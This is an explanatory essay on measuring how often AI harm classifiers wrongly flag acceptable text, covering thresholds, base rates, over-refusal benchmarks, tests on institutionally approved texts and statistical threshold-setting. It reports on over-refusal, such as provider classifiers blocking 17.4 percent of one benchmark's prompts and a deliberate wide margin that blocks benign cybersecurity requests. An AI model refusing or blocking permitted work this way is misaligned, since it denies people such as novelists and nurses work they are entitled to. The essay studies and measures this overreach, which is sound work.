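# Testing AI Harm Classifiers for Overreach with Texts That Institutions Have Already Approved

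## Harm classifiers, thresholds and wrongly blocked text

A harm classifier is a model that scores text for harmful content, such as violence, hate or instructions for building a weapon. Software then flags or blocks any text that scores too high. Social media companies run harm classifiers on what their users post. AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and answers, and sometimes on the text used to train new models.

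Besides missing harmful text, a classifier can overreach by flagging text that should have gone through. This affects people like a novelist writing a murder scene or a nurse asking about a lethal dose. One proposed test is to run the classifier on texts that an institution has already approved (rated television scripts, published books, court opinions, medical literature) and see how many it flags. To judge that proposal, it helps to know how a score becomes a flag and how people count wrong flags today.

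### From a score to a flag

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that takes a user's prompt, a chatbot's response, or both, along with a list of labels to consider. It gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" are scored against each other, while fourteen harm categories, including self-harm, privacy violation and unlicensed medical or legal advice, are scored separately. Any category that reaches 0.5 counts as present. The text counts as unsafe if "unsafe" scores higher than "safe" or if any harm category is present.

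The 0.5 threshold is a choice. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless text, while a higher one does the reverse. Extra rules involve the same tradeoff. When Zaratiana and colleagues added the harm-category rule, the classifier's accuracy score rose by 4.3 points on a set of plainly dangerous prompts and fell by 4.0 points on an OpenAI test set with more borderline material.

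Developers also differ in how many thresholds they set. GLiGuard uses a threshold of 0.5 for everything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier with a separate threshold for each label, so that it can catch more in high-risk categories and wrongly flag less on topics with a lot of legitimate use. An application may block flagged text, log it, or send it to a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "fallback", in which the system hands a flagged biology question to a less capable model.

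A classifier can be more likely to wrongly flag a long text than a short one. HaloGuard is trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, roughly 900 words. For longer texts, its developers split the input into overlapping windows, score each one, and flag the whole text if any window is rated unsafe. If each window of a harmless text had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, a text of 100 windows would have a 63 percent chance of being flagged. An error rate measured on short prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often the same classifier will wrongly flag novels.

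### Four outcomes and the base rate

Imagine a classifier that reads 100,000 posts, of which 300 are truly harmful. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Acceptable | 997 | 98,703 | 99,700 |
| Total | 1,237 | 98,763 | 100,000 |

The 240 harmful posts that the classifier flags are true positives, and the 60 that it misses are false negatives. The 997 acceptable posts that it flags are false positives, and the 98,703 that it leaves alone are true negatives. Three rates follow from these counts:

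- The **false positive rate** is the share of acceptable posts that the classifier flags: 997 out of 99,700, or 1 percent.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful posts that it catches: 240 out of 300, or 80 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of its flags that are right: 240 out of 1,237, or about 19 percent.

So a classifier that is wrong about only one acceptable post in a hundred is still wrong in four flags out of five. There are simply so many more acceptable posts than harmful ones that 1 percent of them swamps the harm. The share of harmful texts in the whole is the base rate, and the relation is:

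precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be almost 99 percent if half of the test set were harmful. At a base rate of 0.3 percent, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.24 percent for even half of the flags to be right.

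The invented base rate is close to one measured on Twitter. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet against Twitter's own policy of the time. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful.

The researchers then ran widely used open-source classifiers and Google's Perspective API, a commercial scoring service, on the tweets. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. They summarised each classifier by its average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well precision is maintained as the threshold drops and recall rises. A random ordering of the tweets would score about 0.003. The best classifier for each language scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish.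 GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, gave a yes or no for each tweet and reached high recall only with very low precision.

Many of the wrongly flagged posts merely resembled hate speech. Among the highest-scoring 0.5 percent of tweets, 38 percent were insults or profanity aimed at no protected group. Other wrongly flagged posts quoted hateful words rather than using them, which philosophers call the use-mention distinction.

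The scores were still useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend using classifiers to decide what human moderators should read first. If the same cutoff were used to block tweets automatically, only about one in twenty blocked tweets would be hateful, by the formula above. The researchers used every classifier off the shelf, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.1, so current classifiers may do better. But with any classifier, a larger share of flags will be wrong when harm is rare.

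### How people measure overreach today

Counting wrong flags requires someone to decide which texts were acceptable. Usually, paid annotators label a few thousand texts, and developers treat those labels as correct ("gold labels") when they score a classifier. On seven such benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average false positive rate of 4.3 percent and missed 9.5 percent of the harmful prompts.

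A review by HaloGuard's developers suggests that labelling mistakes in benchmarks make classifiers look more lax than they are but explain little of their overreach. The developers re-examined 1,420 cases in which their model and the benchmark disagreed. They judged 51.5 percent to be labelling mistakes, 45.6 percent to be errors by the model, and the rest to be ambiguous. Where annotators had marked a prompt as harmful and the model had passed it, the label was wrong 77 percent of the time; one such prompt was "Write a plan for world domination". Where the model had flagged a prompt that annotators had marked as safe, the label was wrong only 3 percent of the time. Correcting the labels cut the miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 percent. The false positive rate fell only from 4.3 to 3.2 percent, and most of that drop came from the larger pool of acceptable prompts after correction.

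Zaratiana and colleagues interpreted GLiGuard's apparent false positives more favourably. They found that annotators had marked prompts such as "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, and concluded that the classifier's true false positive rate is lower than its benchmark results. But they inspected only a subset and give no count. Both teams were also judging their own classifier's errors, and HaloGuard's developers used a rulebook they had written themselves. Independent annotators do not settle the matter either. In the Twitter study, trained native speakers working from a written policy reached an agreement of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

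Another approach is to write harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Collections of these prompts are called over-refusal benchmarks, and the best known is XSTest, from 2023. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six current chatbot models on prompts from several of these benchmarks. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the XSTest prompts, which is close to perfect, but between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of the prompts from FalseReject, a newer benchmark.

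The weakness of this method is that the same models can look nearly flawless or badly overcautious, depending on who wrote the prompts and how hard they tried to provoke a refusal. A nurse can't use either result to estimate how often she will be refused. Developers can also train their models to do well on a collection of prompts once it is public.

A chatbot can refuse a prompt itself, but a separate classifier can also block it. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5 model had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Jordan counted blocks by the provider's separate classifiers on their own and found that, for Opus 5, they blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a deliberately difficult collection. Zaratiana and colleagues compared seven standalone classifiers on responses to XSTest prompts. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 63.4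 to 94.7 out of 100.

Classifiers can also be tested on samples of live traffic, which are less artificial. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the moderation decisions that Bluesky, a social network, publishes. They read 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7 percent of the labels (the precision). In 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as much harm as the service had, a recall of 0.222.

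That precision is far better than any in the Twitter study, but it measures software and human reviewers together. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for a "porn" label and 8.4 days for a "rude" label, and the longer delay suggests human review. The researchers also judged the posts themselves. A random sample of a thousand posts contains few harmful ones, so the recall figure is based on a small count.

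Such audits are rare because most traffic is private. With chatbots, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer reports. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85 percent in testing. A reduction of that size implies that many of the earlier flags were unnecessary, but outsiders can't tell from it how many of the remaining flags are also unnecessary.

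### Seven systems, one text

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested whether competing classifiers agree on which texts are harmful, as they should if harm were a plain property of a text. The study ran 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to hostility or violence. Smaller sets of neutral and positive sentences served as controls.

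For identical hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The target group also affected scores, and its effect differed between systems. OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.417 for sentences about "woke people" and 0.814 for the same phrases about Christians, while Perspective averaged 0.508 and 0.588.

Some of this spread is less worrying than it looks, because a score of 0.6 need not mean the same thing in two systems, and a company can adjust its threshold accordingly. The test sentences are also templates that few people would write, and most of the seven systems now have successors. The results for the control sentences are harder to discount. According to *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, some of the positive sentences praised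 a group but referred to it with a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless of context, while the other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. This looks like a disagreement about what the rule should be, which changing a threshold would not resolve.

### Whose standard?

A flag can be wrong in two senses. It is a classification error if the classifier's own written policy does not support it, and a policy gap if the policy supports it but an institution with reason to care permits the text. Developers' figures mostly cover classification errors. In its documentation for the Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". In the same passage, it explains that it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity, so its classifiers will continue to block some benign requests.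 That choice may well be sensible, but benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose do not count as false positives under this definition, so a classifier could have a false positive rate of zero and still overreach a good deal.

Annotators who follow the developer's policy cannot show where it forbids harmless text, because they will mark as harmful whatever it forbids. Those who use their own judgement disagree with each other, and an over-refusal benchmark only adds its writers' opinion of what is harmless.

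Texts that institutions have already approved can provide an outside check on a harm classifier. Broadcasters, publishers, courts and medical journals have been deciding which texts to let through for decades, for their own reasons and usually before the classifier existed. When a classifier flags one of those texts, its developer disagrees with someone who had no stake in the classifier's score. How much that disagreement counts against the classifier depends on what the institution was approving.

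## What an institution's approval certifies

The case for testing a harm classifier on approved texts is a short argument:

1. An institution approved this text.
2. Approval means that the text is acceptable.
3. The classifier should block only unacceptable text.
4. So a flag on this text is a mistake.
5. The rate of such mistakes on approved texts shows how often the classifier will make them in use.

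Step 4 follows from the three premises before it, but any of those premises could be false. The last step, which infers from approved texts to real use, could also fail.

Premise 1 fails when the text in the test differs from the text that the institution approved. A film board rates the finished film, but a script found online may be an early draft with scenes that the director later cut. Splitting a book into short passages for testing creates the same problem, because no editor approved each passage on its own.

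Premise 2 fails through contamination, when approved texts violate the classifier's policy. Sometimes an editor missed the violation, and sometimes the editor knew what the text contained but was applying a different rule.

Premise 3 fails when developers block acceptable text on purpose, as Anthropic does with its wide safety margin for cybersecurity. Anthropic intends its classifier to flag text inside that margin, so calling such a flag a mistake requires a further argument that the margin is too wide.

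Selection bias or distribution shift can make step 5 fail even if every label in the test is right. Publishers pick long, polished works, while a chatbot's classifier mostly processes short, rough prompts.

The argument also depends on "acceptable" meaning the same thing in premises 2 and 3, which is probably its weakest point. A film board can find a torture scene acceptable for adults who bought a ticket, but it doesn't follow that a chatbot should write one for an anonymous user who might be twelve.

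### Six kinds of approval

"Approval" covers several quite different acts. The table gives the usual practice for six of them, though details vary between countries and institutions.

| Approval | Question | Assumed audience | Unit judged | Record of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age rating | What is the youngest age this suits? | Children of different ages, and their parents | The finished film or episode | Partial: some boards publish the works they reject |
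| Compliance with a broadcast code | Does this programme break the rules for its time slot? | Whoever may be watching at that hour | The programme, with each scene in context | Partial: regulators publish breaches, but broadcasters rarely publish their cuts |
| Editorial acceptance | Is this good, and can we sell it and defend it in court? | Readers who choose to buy it | The whole manuscript | Rarely public |
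| Peer review | Is the work sound, and does it add to the field? | Specialists | The paper | Rarely public |
| Library acquisition | Will our readers want or need this? | The library's own community | The title, often on the strength of reviews | Rarely kept |
| Entry in a public record | Does this document belong to the proceedings? | Anyone | The document, minus details that the rules withhold | Partial: sealing orders and redactions can leave a trace |

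An age rating is the only one of the six approvals that comes in grades. A film rated adults-only is approved for adults but not for children, so a collection of rated scripts is of little use without the ratings.

Approvals alone don't show where an institution draws its line, so its refusals matter too. If a classifier flags 5 percent of a publisher's novels, it would help to know whether the classifier flags 50 percent of the manuscripts the publisher rejected as too harmful, or also 5 percent. Even a full list of rejections might not help much, since publishers reject most manuscripts for reasons unrelated to harm.

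The six acts also differ in how strongly the institution supports the text. Permitting a text only means not stopping it. Endorsing a text means vouching for it, as a journal does for a paper's methods. Recording a text means keeping it because someone said or wrote it, which is why a trial transcript may contain a death threat.

None of these approvals means that making a text available will harm nobody. Age ratings and broadcast codes come closest, since both exist partly to protect viewers. But a journal can rightly endorse a virology paper whose methods a chatbot developer has good reason to block.

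### Classification error or policy gap?

Even when a flag on an approved text is overreach, the flag doesn't show what went wrong. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass et al., 2022) gives an example from employment law, in which a judge spells out the profane name that, according to the plaintiff, her supervisor called her. The judge's sentence normally isn't toxic if toxicity requires an intent to insult, as some researchers define it, but it is toxic under others' definition, which counts any profanity regardless of who is speaking or why.

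Suppose a classifier flags the sentence. The flag is a classification error if the classifier's written policy covers only intentional insults. If the policy covers all profanity, the classifier applied it correctly and the flag reflects a policy gap. The text, the score and the court's approval are the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the policy.

The same is true of a whole corpus. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 1,000 approved texts. Checking those 60 against the written policy might show that the policy supports 10 of the flags, or 50. The flag rate is 6 percent either way, but the remedies are different. If most of the flags are classification errors, the developer should retrain the classifier or raise its threshold. If most come from policy gaps, retraining the classifier to follow the policy more faithfully might make it flag even more approved texts,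 so the developer would have to change the policy.

When an approved text violates the classifier's policy, a developer will tend to see it as contamination in the test, while a critic will see it as evidence that the policy is too broad. The corpus can't settle their disagreement because it shows what the institution decided, but not whether the policy should follow that decision.

Henderson and colleagues found a nearly pure policy gap when they tested a privacy filter on disability decisions from two federal agencies. The filter removes personal health information as defined by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, which doesn't bind either agency. HIPAA's definition includes dates, and 99 percent of the decisions contained them. The filter flagged information in virtually every decision, but mostly because it was applying a rule that the agencies had no duty to follow, so the high flag rate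 doesn't show that the filter was inaccurate.

### The case for borrowing legal standards

If a policy gap is a disagreement between a developer and an institution, the developer needs a reason to give way. Henderson and colleagues make the best case for taking legal institutions seriously. They collected about 256 gigabytes of court opinions, contracts, regulations and other legal texts from 35 sources, and asked what AI developers could learn from the law about filtering language models' training data.

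Their main argument is about how rules on what to publish are made. Courts and governments have long struggled with what to publish and what to withhold, and their rules often come from judges, legislators and policymakers who deliberate in public, where others can object. AI developers' filters, by comparison, were ad hoc. Among the teams behind the major training datasets that Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2022, one had filtered toxic content with a word list, another had used Google's SafeSearch, and a third had dropped whole sources case by case. The training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had no toxicity filter. Developers' policies have become more detailed since then, but developers still often write the rules themselves, as HaloGuard's developers did.

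The legal system also has people with a motive to enforce its rules. Professional codes in the United States, Canada and Britain forbid overtly biased speech by judges and lawyers, and in an adversarial system each side gains by complaining about the other's violations. Henderson and colleagues therefore infer that slurs in modern legal texts are mostly quotations. At least for this one kind of harm, these enforced rules are better evidence than a paid annotator's opinion.

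However, the paper's argument only partly supports a test for overreach. Henderson and colleagues argue that developers should remove at least what courts would remove. A test for overreach also requires that a classifier not block anything a court has let through, which doesn't follow from the first claim. Henderson and colleagues do warn that word lists would block too much by the legal profession's own standards, because the lists catch mere references to offensive language, but they also give a reason to be stricter than a court.

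That reason is how much text a model can read at once. A person reading an opinion can see that a hateful passage is a quotation. Some language models of the time could take in only 512 tokens, a few hundred words. If the quotation filled that space, the model would learn from it as if the opinion's author had meant it. The authors expected court norms to become more reasonable for AI as models read longer texts. Most chatbots now read far more than 512 tokens, but HaloGuard takes in only 1,200 at a time, so a classifier may still receive a quotation without the sentence that introduces it.

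More generally, a rule made for one purpose may not serve another. The Labor Department and the veterans' board both decide disability claims, but about 26 percent of the Labor Department's decisions named a doctor, compared with only 0.36 percent of the board's. Henderson and colleagues attribute the difference to fraud, since dishonest doctors are a bigger problem in workers' compensation and the public therefore has more interest in knowing who they are. A developer who copied either agency's practice might be adopting a solution to a problem they don't have.

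The law also barely polices some harms. Legal norms tolerate implicit bias, and some lawyers feel obliged to use stereotypes when doing so helps a client. Older opinions contain open racism. So a text's presence in a modern US court record is strong evidence that it contains no bank account numbers, decent evidence that the judge didn't use a slur against anyone, and almost no evidence about whether it contains stereotypes. Borrowing a legal standard makes most sense when the classifier's job is similar to the court's, such as screening documents for a legal research tool.

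### The obscenity test

American obscenity law sets an unusually explicit standard for when the state may ban a text. The standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Miller v. California* (1973), which the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes as still the guide in this area. The defendant had mailed brochures advertising illustrated sex books. A restaurant manager and his mother opened an envelope containing five of the brochures and complained to the police.

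Under the test, a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Judged as a whole and by the community's current standards, the work would strike an average person as appealing to a prurient (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex.
- The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- The work, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

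Two of the conditions apply to the work as a whole, so a single passage can't decide whether it is obscene. One explicit chapter doesn't make a serious novel obscene, and the opinion includes an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf won't redeem an otherwise obscene publication.

HaloGuard handles long texts in nearly the opposite way, flagging the whole text if even one window is unsafe. If such a classifier flags the explicit chapter of a novel that a court has cleared, the flag doesn't conflict with the ruling, because the court never ruled that the chapter would be acceptable on its own. If the software then blocks the entire novel, that does conflict with the ruling.

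The Court also wanted juries applying the test to consider a work's effect on an average person, rather than on someone unusually susceptible or sensitive. That makes sense for a law about sexual material, but a developer who blocks instructions for making a pathogen is worried about the rare reader who would follow them, so the average reader's reaction is irrelevant. The Court also accepted that a state may keep some material from children that it couldn't keep from adults, so a book cleared for adults may not be cleared for every chatbot user.

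*Miller* confines obscenity to sexual conduct, so a verdict that a text is not obscene is no evidence about violence, hate or dangerous instructions. The verdict is also local. The Court saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate, and it acknowledged that different juries may reach different conclusions about the same material.

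Before 1973, the Supreme Court had no shared reason for clearing a work. It had reversed obscenity convictions in 31 cases because at least five justices, each applying a separate test, thought the material was protected. Protection also means only that a work is permitted, since Miller v. California (1973) extends it to works of serious value whether or not the government or most people approve of their ideas.

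Most books never go through any of this. No court has ruled on them, and their publishers assume they are legal. For a typical novel, then, premise 1 is true of the publisher but not of the law.

### The scholarly edition of *Mein Kampf*

Adolf Hitler's *Mein Kampf* is a harder test of the argument, because German authorities have treated the same words differently depending on what accompanies them. After the war the state of Bavaria held the copyright and used it to stop new printings. The book itself wasn't banned, as the German political journal APuZ (2015) pointed out, and anyone could buy a second-hand copy. In June 2014, with the copyright due to run out at the end of 2015, Germany's state justice ministers agreed that the authorities should continue to prevent distribution of the text without commentary.

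In January 2016 the Institute of Contemporary History in Munich published a scholarly edition of *Mein Kampf*. According to The Local, only about 780 of its 2,000 pages were to contain Hitler's text. In the Goethe-Institut interview *Annotated edition of "Mein Kampf"*, the lead editor counts 3,700 annotations and says the edition is for everyone, not just specialists. Wirsching (2017), the institute's director, explains in *Hitler, Mein Kampf* that the commentary traces Hitler's sources, corrects his lies and shows which of his ideas the Nazi state carried out. The layout ensures that nobody can read a page of Hitler's text without also seeing the editors' criticism.

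Later that year the far-right publisher Schelm took orders for a reprint with no annotations. DW's *Publisher plans unannotated edition of 'Mein Kampf'* (2016) reported that the scholarly edition was on sound legal ground, while prosecutors were investigating the reprint under the law against inciting hatred. Oberlandesgericht Dresden's *Urteil im Verfahren gegen Enrico B. u.a.* (2024), a court press release, announced the convictions of three people who had helped to sell Schelm's books. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in BGH (2025), largely upheld the guilty verdicts but sent two of the sentences back. The group's stock included an unannotated *Mein Kampf*, but the trial court found incitement across 78 titles, some of them far cruder, so the case doesn't show that a court would punish someone for selling the reprint alone.

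Whether a hate speech classifier is wrong to flag a page of the scholarly edition depends first on the text it was given. If someone stripped out the notes while preparing the test, that text was much closer to Schelm's reprint, which the institute never approved.

If the page still includes the notes, the institute did approve it, but nobody involved thought Hitler's words were harmless. Wirsching describes the text as full of half-truths and hate propaganda. The institute vouched for its commentary and reproduced Hitler's text so that people could study it.

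Bavaria was even more careful to separate permission from endorsement. It promised the project €500,000 in 2012 but then withdrew the money amid the public debate (Gestrich and Schaich, 2017). According to The Local, the state's premier said he couldn't seek a ban on a neo-Nazi party while putting the state's coat of arms on *Mein Kampf*. Yet a spokeswoman for Bavaria's justice ministry said an annotated edition should be legal under certain conditions.

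The flag is then a classification error if the policy allows hateful text for study and criticism. If the policy bans such text in any setting, the flag reflects a gap in the policy, and the developer has a fair defence. A chatbot that recites a passage of *Mein Kampf* on request, without commentary, is acting more like Schelm than like the institute.

Quotations in court judgments raise the same problem. The Federal Court of Justice ruled that judges may show that a book incites hatred by quoting the offending passages in their judgment, without reproducing the entire book. Passages that helped to convict the book's sellers can therefore appear in a lawful public record, where a classifier that ignores context would flag them.

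*Mein Kampf* shows that not every approved text is acceptable, but approval still counts as evidence because a test of thousands of books only requires most of them to be acceptable. A few books like this one can't explain why a classifier flags 20 percent of a publisher's list, though they might account for every flag if it flags only 0.1 percent.

### When the date settles the label

Errors are easier to identify with AI-text detectors, which score how likely it is that AI wrote a text. In *The Limitations of Existing Software in Identifying Content*, Mihăluţe and Mititelu (2025) scanned classical and contemporary poems with one of these tools and found that it could mark authentic poems as AI-generated. Some of the poems were decades or even centuries old. Those poems predate language models, so a flag on any of them must be wrong, regardless of who published the poem, for whom or why.

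Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used the same idea on a larger scale, with 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. At a threshold of 0.5, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of them, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1 percent and GPTZero 0.7 percent. An older open-source detector flagged 95 percent. Because humans wrote all the passages, these flag rates are also false positive rates, and nobody has to read the flagged passages to judge them.

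Labels that are certain also make it easier to set a threshold. Jabarian and Imas propose that a detector's users first choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, such as 0.5 percent. They then adjust each detector's threshold until it meets the cap on human texts, and compare how much AI writing each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5 percent cap without losing accuracy.

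Step 5 of the argument can still fail because a detector's error rate depends on the kind of text. With thresholds tuned to each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.5 percent of the extracts from novels and 2.4 percent of the Amazon reviews. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used 13 detectors to compare 135,389 academic documents with professionally edited versions of them. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others gave it a higher one, although the author and content hadn't changed.

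Old poems may be an especially unrepresentative sample. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) noted a rigid, predictable rhyme scheme in 30.1 percent of the human poems misclassified as AI-written. A lot of older verse rhymes this way, so a test on classical poetry could overstate how often a detector will wrongly flag a modern student's writing.

Harm classifiers can't be tested against a fact like the date a text was written, because whether a text is acceptable depends on the policy, the reader and the setting. Someone therefore has to work out how many of the flags on approved texts were right before calculating an error rate from the flag rate.

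## From an approved corpus to an error rate and a threshold

The simplest version of the test treats every text in an approved corpus as acceptable, so every flag counts as a mistake and the flag rate is the estimated false positive rate.

This one-sided test can measure false positives but not missed harm, because the corpus contains no harmful text. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose a one-sided test for their audit of five moderation services, which let them use age ratings as labels. They collected plot summaries of films and television episodes and counted a summary as acceptable if the work's rating was low enough. If a film is suitable for 13-year-olds, its summary should be too, so a flag on the summary is probably wrong. But a film may have an adult rating because of a scene that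 isn't in its summary, so a classifier that passes the summary hasn't necessarily missed anything.

### Error rates for particular groups

An overall error rate can hide the fact that a classifier is much harder on some subjects than others. Proebsting and colleagues wanted to know whose stories these services would block, so they defined two measures for texts about an identity group:

- The **group false positive rate** is the share of acceptable texts about the group that the classifier flags.
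- The **ratio**, which they call speech suppression, is the group false positive rate divided by the false positive rate for the whole dataset.

A ratio of 1 means the classifier wrongly flags texts about the group at the same rate as texts in general. Suppose it flags 60 of 2,000 approved texts, or 3 percent. If 200 of the texts are about disability and it flags 12 of those, the group rate is 6 percent and the ratio is 2.

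The researchers preferred a ratio to a difference because a ratio reveals disparities even when both rates are small. But rates of 0.2 and 0.1 percent give the same ratio as rates of 40 and 20 percent, so the ratio means little without the rates themselves. The overall rate also includes the group's own texts, so a group that accounts for half of the corpus can't have a ratio above 2, however many of its texts the classifier wrongly flags.

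For services that return scores, Proebsting and colleagues take each text's highest score in any harm category. They then divide the median for acceptable texts about the group by the median for all acceptable texts. This ratio doesn't require a threshold, but it compares typical texts, while wrong flags come from the few acceptable texts with unusually high scores. Two groups could therefore have the same median but very different false positive rates.

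### How much a clean result proves

A classifier that flags none of 300 approved texts may still have a true false positive rate above zero. A classifier that wrongly flags one acceptable text in 200 would flag none of the 300 about 22 percent of the time.

If the true rate is p and the texts are independent, the chance of seeing no flags in n texts is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, since any higher rate would produce at least one flag more than 95 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 texts, the bound is about 1 percent.

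This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications.

The more familiar formula for a margin of error, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are no flags, because the standard error is then zero and the formula implies that the false positive rate is exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula also understates uncertainty in less extreme cases. In their simulations of tests with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate.

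For 6 flags in 1,000 texts, the Wilson interval runs from 0.28 to 1.3 percent. For the 12 flags in 200 texts about disability, it runs from 3.5 to 10.2 percent. The ratio, estimated at 2, could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.4, even before allowing for uncertainty in the overall rate.

Low error rates are especially hard to confirm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind about how often a chatbot produces harmful output, and the same arithmetic applies to wrong flags. If a tester wants to know whether the rate of wrong flags is 1 percent or 0.5 percent, finding none in 458 independent items reduces the odds of the higher rate by 90 percent. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent, finding none in 520 items is very weak evidence, because it reduces those odds by only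 23 percent.

### Setting a threshold with a safety margin

Approved texts can also help a developer choose the threshold. If the developer wants a false positive rate of at most 5 percent, the obvious method is to score the approved texts and pick the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5 percent of them.

Tong, Feng and Li tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). The actual false positive rate was below 5 percent in only about half of them, because a threshold that just fits one sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the sample, did no better.

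Their solution comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which means capping one kind of error and then making the other as small as possible. The developer first chooses two numbers: a, the highest acceptable false positive rate, and d, the tolerable risk that the true rate exceeds a anyway. The method then works as follows:

1. Score n acceptable texts that played no part in training the classifier.
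2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Statisticians call the sorted scores order statistics.
3. For each position k in the list, calculate the risk that using the k-th score as the threshold would produce a false positive rate above a.
4. Choose the lowest position at which that risk is no more than d.

Step 3 needs no knowledge of how the scores are distributed. Imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly a share a of all acceptable texts would exceed. Each text in the sample has a chance of 1 − a of scoring below it. The k-th score is too low only if at least k of the n texts fall below the ideal threshold, so the risk is a binomial probability:

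risk = the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − a)^j × a^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts from n. If scores are tied, the true risk can be lower than this, but not higher.

With 1,000 texts, a cap of 1 percent and a risk of 5 percent, the method picks the fifth-highest score as the threshold. The classifier then flags only four of the 1,000 texts, or 0.4 percent, which leaves enough margin to be confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. With 10,000 texts it can flag 83, or 0.83 percent, because a larger sample needs a smaller margin.

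A sample can also be too small for the method to work. The highest threshold available is the highest score in the sample, and the risk that this is still too low is (1 − a)^n, so n must be large enough that (1 − a)^n is at most d.

| Highest acceptable false positive rate (a) | Texts needed for 95% confidence (d = 5%) | Texts needed for 99% confidence (d = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
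| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, the classifier needed a false positive rate of about 0.24 percent for half of its flags to be right. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it meets that rate takes at least 1,247 independent texts. Famous books may not count as independent, because the classifier's underlying language model may have been trained on them.

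### What a strict threshold costs

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related method, conformal calibration, on spam and phishing filters. The method compares each new email with a set of legitimate ones and flags it only if very few of them scored as high. Its guarantee is weaker than that of Tong and colleagues, because it keeps the false positive rate below the cap *a* on average across many possible samples, rather than with a chosen confidence for the sample in hand. But it needs only 99 texts for a cap of 1 percent, while the method of Tong and colleagues needs 299.

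The researchers used 2,000 legitimate emails and set a 1 percent cap on the false positive rate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, an ordinary threshold tuned on labelled emails gave a false positive rate of 4.0 percent and a recall of 93.8 percent. Conformal calibration lowered the false positive rate to 0.8 percent and recall to 87.5 percent. With GPT-4o, it lowered the false positive rate from 1.5 to 0.1 percent, but recall fell from 88.7 to 56.4 percent, which the researchers considered too low to use.

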